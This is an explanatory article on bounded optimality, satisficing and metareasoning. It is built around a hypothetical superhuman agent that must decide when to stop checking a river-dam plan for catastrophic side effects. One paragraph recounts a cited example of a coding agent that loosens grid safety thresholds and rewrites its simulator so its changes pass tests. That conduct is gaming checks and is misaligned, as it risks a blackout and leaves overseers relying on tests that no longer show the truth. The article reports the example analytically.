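# Bounded optimality and resource-rational models of superhuman agents

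## Why a very capable agent might still overlook something

Bounded optimality is a standard of good decision-making for agents with limited time and computing power. An agent meets it by running the best program its hardware allows, which includes stopping deliberation at the right moment. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, and psychologists have since used it to explain why people think the way they do. The idea is also relevant to whether a possible future machine, far more capable than any person but still finite, would act while there was some chance that it had missed a disastrous consequence.

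Suppose an agent that plans better than any human team has designed a scheme for a large river, with new dams, rebuilt spillways and a single system that controls every gate along it. The agent has spent weeks checking the plan for harmful consequences and has fixed the ones it found. The construction crews are ready, and the agent must decide whether to start building or spend another day searching for problems.

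### What one more day is worth

The usual tool for such a decision is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s given a) × U(s), summed over the outcomes s

The rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian trace this idea to Aristotle's ethics and credit Frank Ramsey (1931) and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947) with the formal version.

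Here are some invented figures for the river, with dollars standing in for utility. Each day of delay costs $10 million in lost power and flood damage. If the plan contains a fatal flaw, the dams fail one after another and the loss is $1 trillion. One more day of checking has an even chance of finding the flaw, if there is one, and repairing it costs next to nothing. The expected loss then depends on how likely a flaw still is after the weeks of searching:

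| Chance that a fatal flaw remains | Expected loss if work starts today | Expected loss after one more day of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $60 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $15 million |

If the chance of a problem is 1 in 10,000, the agent should keep looking. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, another day of looking costs $10 million and saves an expected $5 million, so the agent should stop looking and start, even though the possible loss is a hundred thousand times the cost of the day.

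That verdict depends on the agent's decision rule as well as on the figures. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a "max-min" rule alongside the expected-value rule. A max-min agent supposes that the worst will happen and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. If a cascade of failing dams is worse than anything that could happen without the scheme, a max-min agent never builds, however long it has checked. Intelligence alone doesn't settle which rule to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that decision theory does not rank one criterion as more intelligent than another, and that it takes preferences as given. So the claim that a rational agent would accept some small risk assumes an agent that weighs probabilities against losses.

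The collapse of the dams would be a *side effect*, meaning a consequence of an action that is no part of the goal for which the agent chose it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, uses a different definition, under which an action has side effects if, compared with doing nothing, it changes designated things outside the agent, such as ledgers, databases or production systems, and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change. A payment would then count even when paying was the goal. The first definition suits the river example better, though irreversibility matters there too, since a *catastrophe* here means a very large loss that nobody can undo. The *residual risk* is the probability, after all checking is done, that the action has a catastrophic side effect the agent has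 not noticed. The left-hand column of the table shows three possible values. A *superhuman agent* is one that outperforms the best humans at the tasks in question but still has finite computing power.

Overlooking a harm is also different from seeing it and not caring. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent could make them without overlooking that risk, because its reward doesn't account for the blackout. The paper's broader observation that damage on this scale takes competence still applies to the river example.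 An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get a code change accepted, let alone black out a region.

### Why perfect rationality gives no answer

The river agent has to work out a figure like 1 in 100,000 for itself, which uses up the computing time it is trying to ration.

The classical theory of choice does not allow for an agent that overlooks what its own information implies. A perfectly rational agent, as Russell and Subramanian define it, acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has. For example, as soon as it received a survey of a riverbed, it would know everything the survey implied for every dam on the river. Such an agent can still be wrong, because perfect rationality does not require omniscience. If no survey recorded a fault in the rock under one of the dams, the agent does not know about the fault. But it cannot have all the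 relevant facts and fail to draw the conclusion. It might therefore benefit from waiting a day for a new survey, but never from spending a day on further thought.

For a perfectly rational agent, the question about the extra day has a trivial answer that doesn't help any other agent. Simon described the problem differently, noting that the classical scheme requires the agent to specify every possible outcome of every action, which leaves "no room in the scheme for 'unanticipated consequences.'" The table above departs from this scheme by treating "a flaw that the search has missed" as a single outcome with a probability, although the agent cannot say what the flaw is. Engineers do something similar when they estimate from past projects how many faults a review tends to miss. This is sensible, but it means forecasting the agent's own failures of reasoning, which a perfectly rational agent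 does not have.

Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, adds that nobody can maximise utility even on a chessboard, a tiny, fully visible part of the world with known rules. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of a universal agent, maximises expected reward over a class containing every computable environment but does not account for its own computation. The same paper notes that even an environment with a short description can require extensive computation to predict. The equations for flowing water fit on a page, but it is much harder to predict how all the gates on a river will affect the water in a once-a-century storm.

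Calculative rationality is a more modest standard that doesn't require an instant answer. A calculatively rational agent *eventually* returns the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) note that this standard requires the answer to be computable but doesn't limit the resources the computation may use. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. A short essay on bounded optimality in the online magazine Edge notes that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

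Suppose the river scheme has 300 gates, valves and relays, each either working or broken. That gives 2^300 combinations of faults, or about 2 × 10^90. A machine that examined 10^30 of them every second, far more than any existing computer could, would need roughly 10^60 seconds to check them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The agent would not go through the combinations one by one. It would try to prove that whole classes of them are harmless, and a more capable agent would presumably prove more. But such proofs can cover every combination only if the plan is unusually orderly, and the agent would also need to check that it is.

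### Stopping at good enough

Simon's own answer was to give up on finding the best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes "bounded rationality" as his shorthand for replacing economists' perfectly rational chooser with one suited to cognitively limited agents. His best-known model of such an agent is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level and stops searching once it finds an option that reaches it.

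Simon illustrates the search for a satisfactory option with a house sale. The owner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so waiting for the best conceivable offer isn't practical. The same idea can narrow a search. The chooser starts with only a rough picture of which actions lead to which outcomes, looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, and refines the picture only where it involves those outcomes. The chooser then looks for an action whose possible results all fall inside the set. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions and needed to consider fewer than 100 of the roughly 10^24 legal continuations that sixteen moves, eight a side, allow.

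Simon's satisficing procedure is much closer to what a finite planner could do, but it is less reassuring as a way of looking for side effects. It guarantees a satisfactory result if the agent has established that *every* possible outcome of the chosen action is satisfactory, and for a river scheme the whole difficulty is establishing that. Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* quotes Simon's later remark that people can satisfice either by finding the best solution for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. A superhuman planner that optimises its scheme inside an excellent simulation is doing the first, so it hasn't checked the scheme against anything the simulation leaves out.

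Satisficing also requires a way to choose the aspiration level. The satisficing rule "Stop when the residual risk is below 1 in 50,000" happens to be right for the invented figures, but with other costs it would be reckless or far too cautious. According to Russell and Subramanian, researchers calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but the work produced no general account of how a limited agent *ought* to be designed.

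How much this matters depends on the stakes. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) treats an agent that eliminates every risk on a trivial task as irrational rather than cautious, because it has ignored the resources its own deliberation uses. That seems right. The blog essay *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) makes the same case for choosing a restaurant, finds it slightly less obvious for choosing a university, and allows that it may be "flatly unpersuasive" when the outcome can mean life or death. Yet the table shows that the cost of delay still matters when the loss is a trillion dollars. High stakes lower the risk at which it makes sense to stop, but not to zero, unless the agent treats the loss as infinite or ignores probabilities.

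The river agent therefore needs a standard that puts the resources used in thinking on the same scale as the quality of the action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes how this works in practice, with an agent continuously deciding how much computation, information, money, risk and human attention to spend on deciding. Russell goes further and argues that "the rational action" makes no sense for a bounded system, since it amounts to asking what to do when one cannot calculate what to do. In his view, one can only ask which configuration does best on average across the decisions the system will face. Bounded optimality makes that idea precise by judging the agent's program against every other program its machine could run.

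### Two intuitions and three questions

People's first reactions to the river case tend to go one of two ways.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls it self-refuting to imagine an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements but so "imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through elementary blunders. On this view, an agent able to cause a catastrophe would also be able to foresee it.

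Any finite agent leaves some consequences unchecked, because there are always more than it has time to trace. A bigger computer lets it trace more, but not all of them.

Pinker's essay lends some support to the second view as well. He denies that any real system will be Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that computes the whole future from the position of every particle, because knowledge has to come from engaging with the world at the pace events unfold. The two intuitions may not conflict, because his argument is about elementary blunders, and a flaw that survives weeks of superhuman searching is not elementary.

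Mistakes usually matter less in contests, where the stronger side can often survive them, than in dams, where a single uncorrected error may cause a failure. The case of contests supports a reader's comment on the forum post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, which accepts that mistakes will happen but doubts that they matter much, pointing out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, yet humans remain vastly superior to chimpanzees in any conflict. Bengio (2024), a computer scientist, includes confidently wrong predictions of harm, especially catastrophic harm, among the things people cannot risk from a superintelligent AI.

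The river case runs together three questions that could have different answers.

Whether a very capable agent overlooks something depends partly on whether it accepts any risk. The *accepted risk* is the residual risk at which an agent stops checking and acts, which is 1 in 50,000 with the figures above. It could be far lower if delay did no harm, and a max-min agent might never act.

An agent may accept the risk of overlooking something with or without knowing how large that risk is. It might explicitly estimate the risk at 1 in 100,000 before starting work. Or it might follow a fixed rule, such as searching for three weeks and then building, which its designers tuned to strike the same balance between delay and risk, without estimating the risk itself. Both agents would start building on the same morning and run the same risk, but only the first could report the figure to someone who might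 object.

A more capable agent finds more flaws in a day, which lowers the residual risk. But it can also take on larger plans in which more can go wrong, and the time it spends checking them may be more valuable. The probability of a catastrophe can fall while the expected loss rises. If the risk per plan falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million while the possible loss grows from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, a catastrophe is ten times less likely, but the expected loss per plan rises from $10 million to $100 million.

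## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality grew out of attempts to include the time and effort of thinking in the theory of choice. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good separated ordinary rationality, which he called type I, from *type II rationality*, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Russell and Subramanian, who quote this definition, illustrate it with chess. A type II player with a time limit for each move carries out the sequence of calculations that leads to the best move that can be found in that time.

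AI researchers began using the term "bounded optimality" in the mid-1980s. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied it to a system that picks the available reasoning strategy whose result is worth most after subtracting the cost of computing it. His example is a program looking after an intensive-care patient whose breathing symptoms are changing fast. The program must estimate the probability of some condition before deciding on a costly treatment. Repeated random sampling eventually gives a more precise estimate, but a cruder strategy that leaves out parts of the medical model gives a usable one sooner. Under moderate time pressure, sampling is the better choice. If the patient's oxygen level starts to fall, the program has less time to decide, and the cruder strategy becomes better.

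Choosing a strategy takes computation too, and so does deciding how much effort to put into choosing. Horvitz notes in a footnote that designers will have to cap this effort by experience or rule of thumb to avoid an infinite regress. Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper deals with the regress by changing what the designer optimises.

### The definitions

An *agent function* completely describes an agent's behaviour by specifying an action for every sequence of percepts (sensor readings, messages and so on) that the agent might have received up to a given moment. The action may be null, for example when the agent is still thinking. A day that the river agent spends checking its plan is therefore a long run of null actions.

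An *environment* consists of a set of possible world states, a starting state, and two rules. One rule determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the other determines what the agent perceives. The first rule also applies to the null actions, so the world keeps changing during them, and the river can flood while the agent is still checking.

The *architecture* is the machine that runs the agent's program. Formally, it is a fixed interpreter, M. At each time step, M takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. M can execute only a finite number of instructions per step.

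A *program* is anything the architecture M can run. Each program produces an agent function when it runs on M. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* if some program on M produces it, and many agent functions are not feasible. Feasibility is a much stronger condition than computability, because the program has to produce its output at the right moment and not just eventually.

The *value* of a program is the average utility of the histories it brings about:

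V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(history that program l produces on machine M in environment E), summed over the environments E in the set **E**

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E. The utility function U scores a whole history of the world, so it already accounts for the effects of delay without a separate term. U is the designer's utility function, and the definition doesn't require the agent to contain an explicit copy of it, though some agents do.

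A *bounded-optimal* agent is one that runs the best of the available programs:

l_opt = the program l, among all those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

A perfectly rational agent maximises the same quantity over all agent functions, including those that no program on M could produce. Bounded optimality differs only in restricting the choice to programs that M can run, which ensures that a bounded-optimal program always exists. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess against grandmasters. The memory holds 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number about 20 million digits long. Most don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions and is therefore bounded-optimal for that computer.

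### Why the definition is about programs

It might seem more natural to ask for the best action in each situation, or for the best deliberation before each action.

Asking for the best action every time leads back to perfect rationality, which no real machine can achieve outside trivial environments.

Good's type II standard takes into account the resources that thinking uses, but it requires the best sequence of calculations for each decision, which must itself be found. In chess, the ideal deliberation would examine only the few lines of play that reveal the strongest move, but a player who already knew which lines those were would hardly need to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the calculations is often harder than the original problem. *Learning to Select Computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes selecting computations optimally as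 intractable. Good proposed a fairly simple procedure for chess that was far from optimal. If the standard applies to one decision at a time, it is hard to see how an agent could justify using such a procedure, since a better sequence of calculations is always available in principle.

A program, however, has to handle every situation the agent will meet, and it includes the method for deciding how long to think. If that method is slow, the agent acts late and the program scores worse. The regress ends there, because the agent only has to run a program that does well overall, without proving as it runs that it is thinking for the right length of time. *From Grind to Grasp* similarly counts selecting computations and updating beliefs as part of an agent's work, along with reading its observations. The type II standard and bounded optimality coincide only when the designer is building an agent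 for a single decision in a single situation.

Optimising programs can also change the equilibrium in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. If the players have unlimited computing power and play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine with a limited number of internal states. They regard this as a bounded-optimality result in which memory, rather than speed, is limited.

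The program that performs best overall may not perform best in a particular case. Hüllermeier and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning. The ideal predictor makes the best possible prediction for every input, but a given type of model may not be able to represent it. Of the predictors the model can represent, the best one has the lowest average error, but it still makes worse predictions than the ideal for some inputs.

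The best program for a limited agent can also stop being the best as the agent learns more. In certain settings without such limits, a policy that is optimal at one step is still optimal at the next, which is known as Bellman's principle. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical paper on how optimal policies and their environments change over time, notes that this does not hold in general for constrained agents. For example, the best river-planning program for a certain computer might have only crude routines for limestone, because limestone beds are rare and better routines would take up memory that is needed more often for other problems. If a survey then shows that the river being planned for runs over limestone, a different program would do better from then on.

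### A mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian wanted to show that designers could build bounded-optimal agents, so they picked a problem small enough to solve completely. An automated mail sorter reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can use neural networks of different sizes, and the larger ones are slower but more accurate. A program is a fixed sequence of networks. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine acts on the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

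If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program is a single network, the most accurate one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time carries a fixed penalty, the best program is again a single network, the one whose accuracy minus its total time penalty is highest.

An unpredictable deadline makes the problem harder. The paper gives an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure alone has a 30 per cent chance of finishing, so its average value is 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an average value of 0.25. No other sequence does better, so the best program can be one that never produces the answer worth 0.7.

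For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy rises quickly with time, from about 59 per cent for the 1-second network to about 99 per cent for the 5-second one. They calculated the best sequence of networks and compared it with the best single network. Both performed best at around six letters a minute, where the sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility per second on the same hardware. In a separate test, the sequence's advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less regular.

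The proof shows that no other sequence of these networks does better, given their accuracies, their running times and the pattern of arrivals. It does not cover other kinds of program, such as one that first examines the handwriting and then chooses a network. The 7 per cent figure comes from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorting office might gain more or less.

Even the optimal sorter sends some letters to the wrong bin. These errors do little harm here, because a misdirected letter scores zero, which is the lowest score any letter can get.

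### Allowing for a faster machine

Proving that a program is the best one for a particular machine is usually too hard, and a small change to the machine could make a different program the best. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors. They care whether a sorting method takes time proportional to n² or to n log n, but not whether one step runs twice as fast.

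*Asymptotic bounded optimality* applies the same tolerance to agents. A program has this property if there is some constant k such that, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. A version for memory uses a machine with k times more memory. Russell and Subramanian mostly compare the programs' worst results in environments of a given complexity, and require the condition to hold only above some level of complexity. Another version compares average results.

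This looser standard allows more general results, such as a "universal" program that works without being given the deadline in advance. It runs a program designed for a deadline of one time unit, then one designed for two units, then four, eight, and so on. If each of these is the best for its own deadline, the universal program needs a machine at most four times faster to match a program designed for the actual deadline. Rounding the deadline up to the next power of two accounts for a factor of up to two, and running all the shorter programs first accounts for another factor of up to two. The universal program still needs a stopping condition, either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target for the quality of the answer.

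A program with this property is, in the authors' words, "basically along the right lines", since better hardware would make up for its faults. But the definition sets no limit on k, and they would not be happy with a program with an enormous k. The property also gives little information about how the program compares with others on the same machine.

### Two programs and a rare disaster

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two programs can run on the same machine. Program A does 1,000 tasks a day, each worth 1, and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with a loss of D. Program B checks every task for the disaster and never causes it, but checking takes time, so it does only 900 tasks a day. The last two rows of the table show the same programs on a machine twice as fast, which speeds both up equally.

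| Machine | Program | Tasks a day | Expected disasters a day | Expected value a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 − 0.001 × D |
| Original | B | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Twice as fast | A | 2,000 | 0.002 | 2,000 − 0.002 × D |
| Twice as fast | B | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

On the original machine, A is better than B when 0.001 × D is less than 100, that is, when D is below 100,000. If these are the only two programs and D is 50,000, A is worth 950 a day and is the bounded-optimal choice, although it causes a disaster about once every 1,000 days.

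On the faster machine, A is better when 0.002 × D is less than 200, so the break-even value of D is still 100,000. Each check takes less time, but each hour could now produce twice as much other work. The choice between the programs therefore stays the same, but A now causes a disaster about once every 500 days. A real designer might use the extra speed for a third program with a quicker check, which the general formula for accepted risk, given later, allows for.

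Program A is wrong in rare cases by design. On the one task in a million that ends in disaster, checking would have been better, and a perfectly rational agent with enough information to foresee the disaster would have avoided it. But A's designer can't fix this without a tradeoff, because any check that catches the bad case also slows down the other 999,999 tasks. With D at 50,000, the slowdown loses more value than the disasters do.

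Program A also need not represent the risk it runs. It could be a list of instructions for doing tasks, with no reference to the one-in-a-million figure, the value of D or a disaster. The designer may have compared A with B, or a training process may have favoured A because it scored better on average. An agent can therefore be bounded-optimal without having weighed the danger.

D is the loss measured by the designer's utility function. If a disaster costs its victims 5 million but the utility function includes only the 50,000 the owner would have to pay, A is still the bounded-optimal program for that utility function.

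The example also shows how weak the asymptotic standard can be when disasters are possible. If D is 550,000, A is worth 450 a day, half as much as B, and is clearly the wrong program for the machine. But on a machine twice as fast, A is worth 900 a day, which matches B on the original machine. A therefore meets the average-case standard with k equal to 2, even though A causes disasters twice as often on the faster machine. Extra speed stops helping A only when D reaches 1 million, because the average task then does no net good.

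### Who supplies the probabilities, and who finds the program

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for a particular set of environments, each with a probability that somebody has to supply. If those probabilities are badly wrong, the program may do poorly in the real world. Russell describes the best program as best for a given machine and for the class of environments its designer has in mind, and he argues that researchers can make progress by starting with very restricted machines and environments. That works well for a mail sorter, because the designer can measure how letters arrive. The probabilities are harder to estimate for the river agent, because nobody has built enough systems like its scheme to count how often they fail.

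Part of Russell and Subramanian's answer is that an agent's components can be learned from experience. They suppose that a learning algorithm produces the decision procedures and estimates how good each one is. If every procedure is within ε of the best of its kind, and every estimate is within ε_q of the truth, then with high probability the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q. The learning algorithm requires no assumptions about what the correct rule looks like, but it does require the environment to stay statistically the same, which Russell and Subramanian call too restrictive.

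Testing is much less help with rare disasters. A designer who tests program A on 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. The designer would then estimate A at 1,000 a day and B at 900, whatever the value of D. For a reliable estimate, the designer would need millions of trials or a way to work out the risk without waiting for a disaster.

The worst-case version of asymptotic bounded optimality does not use probabilities, but it is extremely cautious, like the max-min rule. On a day when A causes one disaster, A does worse than B if D exceeds 100, although on average it does worse only if D exceeds 100,000.

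The other common objection is that bounded optimality only moves the difficulty from the agent, which no longer has to find the best action in time, to the designer, who has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian largely accept this. They joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are many possible programs. Even for their simple sequences of procedures, the difficulty depends on how the deadline is distributed. If the distribution is exponential, the work of finding the best sequence grows only with the square of the number of procedures. For arbitrary distributions, they cite a result by John Binder that any method that can only look up the distribution one point at a time needs an exponential number of lookups in the worst case.

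Moving the problem to the design stage still helps, because a designer can search for a program before the agent starts work, without the agent's deadlines. It helps less if the agent has to improve its own program while it works. Russell and Subramanian expect that such an agent, if its program is too small to handle everything it will encounter, would have to plan over a shorter horizon and rewrite its program as it became obsolete.

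Later work has used bounded optimality more to frame problems than to derive provably optimal designs. In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) report that AI, cognitive science and neuroscience are converging again on a shared view of the computational basis of intelligence. They list procedures for large-scale inference under uncertainty among the advances. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, apply bounded optimality to theories of human behaviour. The description of a NeurIPS workshop, *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning*, mentions research that uses the idea to re-examine the evidence for human irrationality. Hüllermeier and colleagues (2021) looked at software that automatically searches for good machine-learning methods, and their impression was that existing tools do not manage their own search in a provably optimal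 way.

So even if the river agent far outperforms every human engineer, that is not evidence that it is running the best program its hardware allows. A program that falls short of the best is also not necessarily more dangerous. When D is 50,000, for example, B is the worse program, but it is the one that never causes a disaster.

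## Metareasoning: deciding which computations are worth doing

A designer can set some of an agent's thinking time in advance, as with the mail sorter's fixed sequence of networks, but an agent that plans dams on unfamiliar rivers has to decide more of it while it works. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop thinking and act. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes it as solving the problem of how to solve a problem.

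In the standard approach, an agent judges whether a computation is worth doing as economists judge whether information is worth buying. In their theory, a survey is worth its price if it is likely enough to change a decision for the better. A computation can also improve a decision, though it brings in no new facts from outside. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson applied this theory to computations in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea for chess that year.

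### What a check is worth

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the agent's choice from doing a computation, minus what the computation costs:

VOC(c) = E[EU of the best action after c] − EU of the best action now − cost of c

The first term is an average because the agent doesn't yet know how the computation will turn out.

Suppose a plan gains 200 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden fault that costs 1,000,000. The expected loss from the fault is 100, so acting at once is worth 100. Suppose the agent can also buy a perfect check. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the check finds nothing and the agent goes ahead and gains 200. In the remaining case, it finds the fault and the agent drops the plan and gets 0. The average is 199.98, which is 99.98 more than acting at once, so the check is worth buying at any price below 99.98. At a price of 60, its value of computation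 is 39.98. At a price of 150, the value is −50.02, and the agent acts without checking.

An agent that has done this calculation can state the risk it is taking. It accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 and has declined a check that would have removed that risk. Program A in the earlier example also took a risk, but the program contained no estimate of that risk.

The price worth paying depends on how likely the fault is:

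| Chance of the fault | Best choice without a check | Value of that choice | Highest price worth paying for a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Act | 190 | 9.998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Act | 100 | 99.98 |
| 1 in 5,000 | Either | 0 | 199.96 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Drop the plan | 0 | 199.80 |

The check is always worth less than 200 to the agent, however large the possible loss, because the agent can drop the plan and give up only the 200. If the check uses resources worth 150, the agent acts without checking when the chance of a fault is below about 1 in 6,665. If the check uses resources worth only 50, that threshold drops to about 1 in 20,000.

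Real checks are rarely perfect. If a check finds the fault only half the time and never raises a false alarm, it is worth 49.99 before costs, and a clean result leaves a risk of about 1 in 20,000.

Subtracting the cost as a separate term is also a simplification. Horvitz allowed a computation's benefit and cost to depend on each other. They would for the river agent, because a month's delay could push construction into the flood season and change which plan is best.

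### The stopping rule

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into working programs in a series of papers that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Their rule has two steps:

1. Keep doing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive one.
2. Take the action that now has the highest expected utility.

The rule needs an estimate of what each computation might reveal. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first published in 1990, gives the formula for a game-playing program whose current best move is worth α and which is considering a closer look at some other move:

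expected benefit = ∫ p(x) × (x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

Here p(x) is the probability density of the other move's estimated value after the closer look. Values below α add nothing, because the program would keep its current choice. If no result could raise the other move's estimated value above α, the program skips the computation as irrelevant. A closer look at the current best move likewise matters only if that move's estimated value might fall below the second-best move's.

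In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald report that their program for the board game Othello soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play only when they cannot affect the result. Both programs judged positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined far fewer. A refined version in Russell's paper won six games to two against an alpha-beta program that looked six moves ahead, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and Russell calls the results preliminary. The position counts also leave out the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine.

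### Computations as actions

The stopping rule handles one computation at a time, whereas Hay and colleagues model an agent's whole deliberation as a *metalevel decision process*, in which computations are actions. The state is the list of results so far, and in each state the agent can either compute again or stop. Each computation reduces utility by a fixed amount c and adds a result to the list, drawn from the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible results. Stopping yields the expected utility of whichever real action then looks best. The value of a deliberation policy is the expected utility of the action it finally chooses, minus c times the expected number of computations.

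Callaway and colleagues define the value of computation in this setting as the expected improvement from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the total cost of the computations performed. A computation's value therefore includes the benefit of later computations that it makes useful.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the hidden-fault example, perfect information is worth 99.98. If the agent can run only small checks, with c = 10, the best policy runs fewer than ten of them on average.

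That limit applies to the average, and a single deliberation can run much longer. Hay and colleagues give an example with two actions. One succeeds half the time, and the other is equally likely to have a success rate of one-third or two-thirds. The agent can simulate the second action, losing a fixed amount of utility each time. For some values of that amount, the agent should continue until simulated successes and failures differ by two. But the counts can keep becoming equal again, and each time they do, the next simulation is worth as much as the first. An agent following the best possible policy can therefore lose more utility to simulation than the decision was worth.

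The value of a check also depends on what else the agent could do. In another of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent can find out either option's value, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. The agent also has a fallback of known value. If the fallback is very poor, checking option 1 has an expected benefit of 0.25 before the 0.2 is subtracted. Checking option 2 on its own has no benefit, since the agent would choose option 2 whatever it found. If the fallback is worth 1, checking option 2 has an expected benefit of 0.375, more than the 0.25 from checking option 1. An agent therefore can't rank its checks once and work down the list, because a change in the alternatives can reorder them.

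An agent also has to decide when to compute. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, considers a language model that receives its input piece by piece and can start work before the question arrives. In a toy example with invented figures, indexing all the material takes 3.25 seconds of processor time and, if there is enough time to finish, always delivers on time. Guessing the question takes at most 2.75 seconds but delivers on time only if the guess is right. With 3.5 seconds available, indexing is better than a guess with a 60 per cent chance of success, but with 2.75 seconds there isn't enough time to index. The river agent has a similar choice between checking a draft that may change and waiting for the final plan, which leaves less time to check it.

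### Two checks that are worthless apart

Working out the best sequence of computations itself takes a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald had their programs value each computation as if it were the last before acting. They acknowledged that this assumption was "untenable in general".

Suppose the hidden fault is a mismatch between two control stations. Each station records gate positions by one of two equally likely methods, and the two stations' methods differ in 1 case in 10,000. A mismatch would cost 1,000,000. The agent can look up either station's method at a cost of 20.

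Looking up one station doesn't reveal whether the two agree. The chance of a mismatch is still 1 in 10,000 and the plan is still worth 100, but the agent has lost 20 by doing the lookup. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore values each lookup at −20 and starts building. Looking up both stations would reveal any mismatch for certain, which is worth 99.98 before subtracting 40 for the lookups. By skipping them, the agent gives up a net gain of 59.98 and takes a risk it should have removed.

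Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule performs a computation only when the best policy would perform one too, so it can stop too early but never too late. They note that it tends to stop too early because changing an agent's mind often takes more than one computation. Stopping too early is the more dangerous error for an agent looking for disasters, and disasters that require a combination of failures are common in engineering.

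Stopping under the one-step rule is correct if the rule would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. The mismatch fails this test, because after one lookup the rule would call for the other. The test is only a partial safeguard, because examining all those later states takes computation that the formula doesn't count.

### Reasoning about reasoning

In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage asked whether decision theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. His example was a person betting on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory, the person would have to work out the digit, even if that cost more than the prize.

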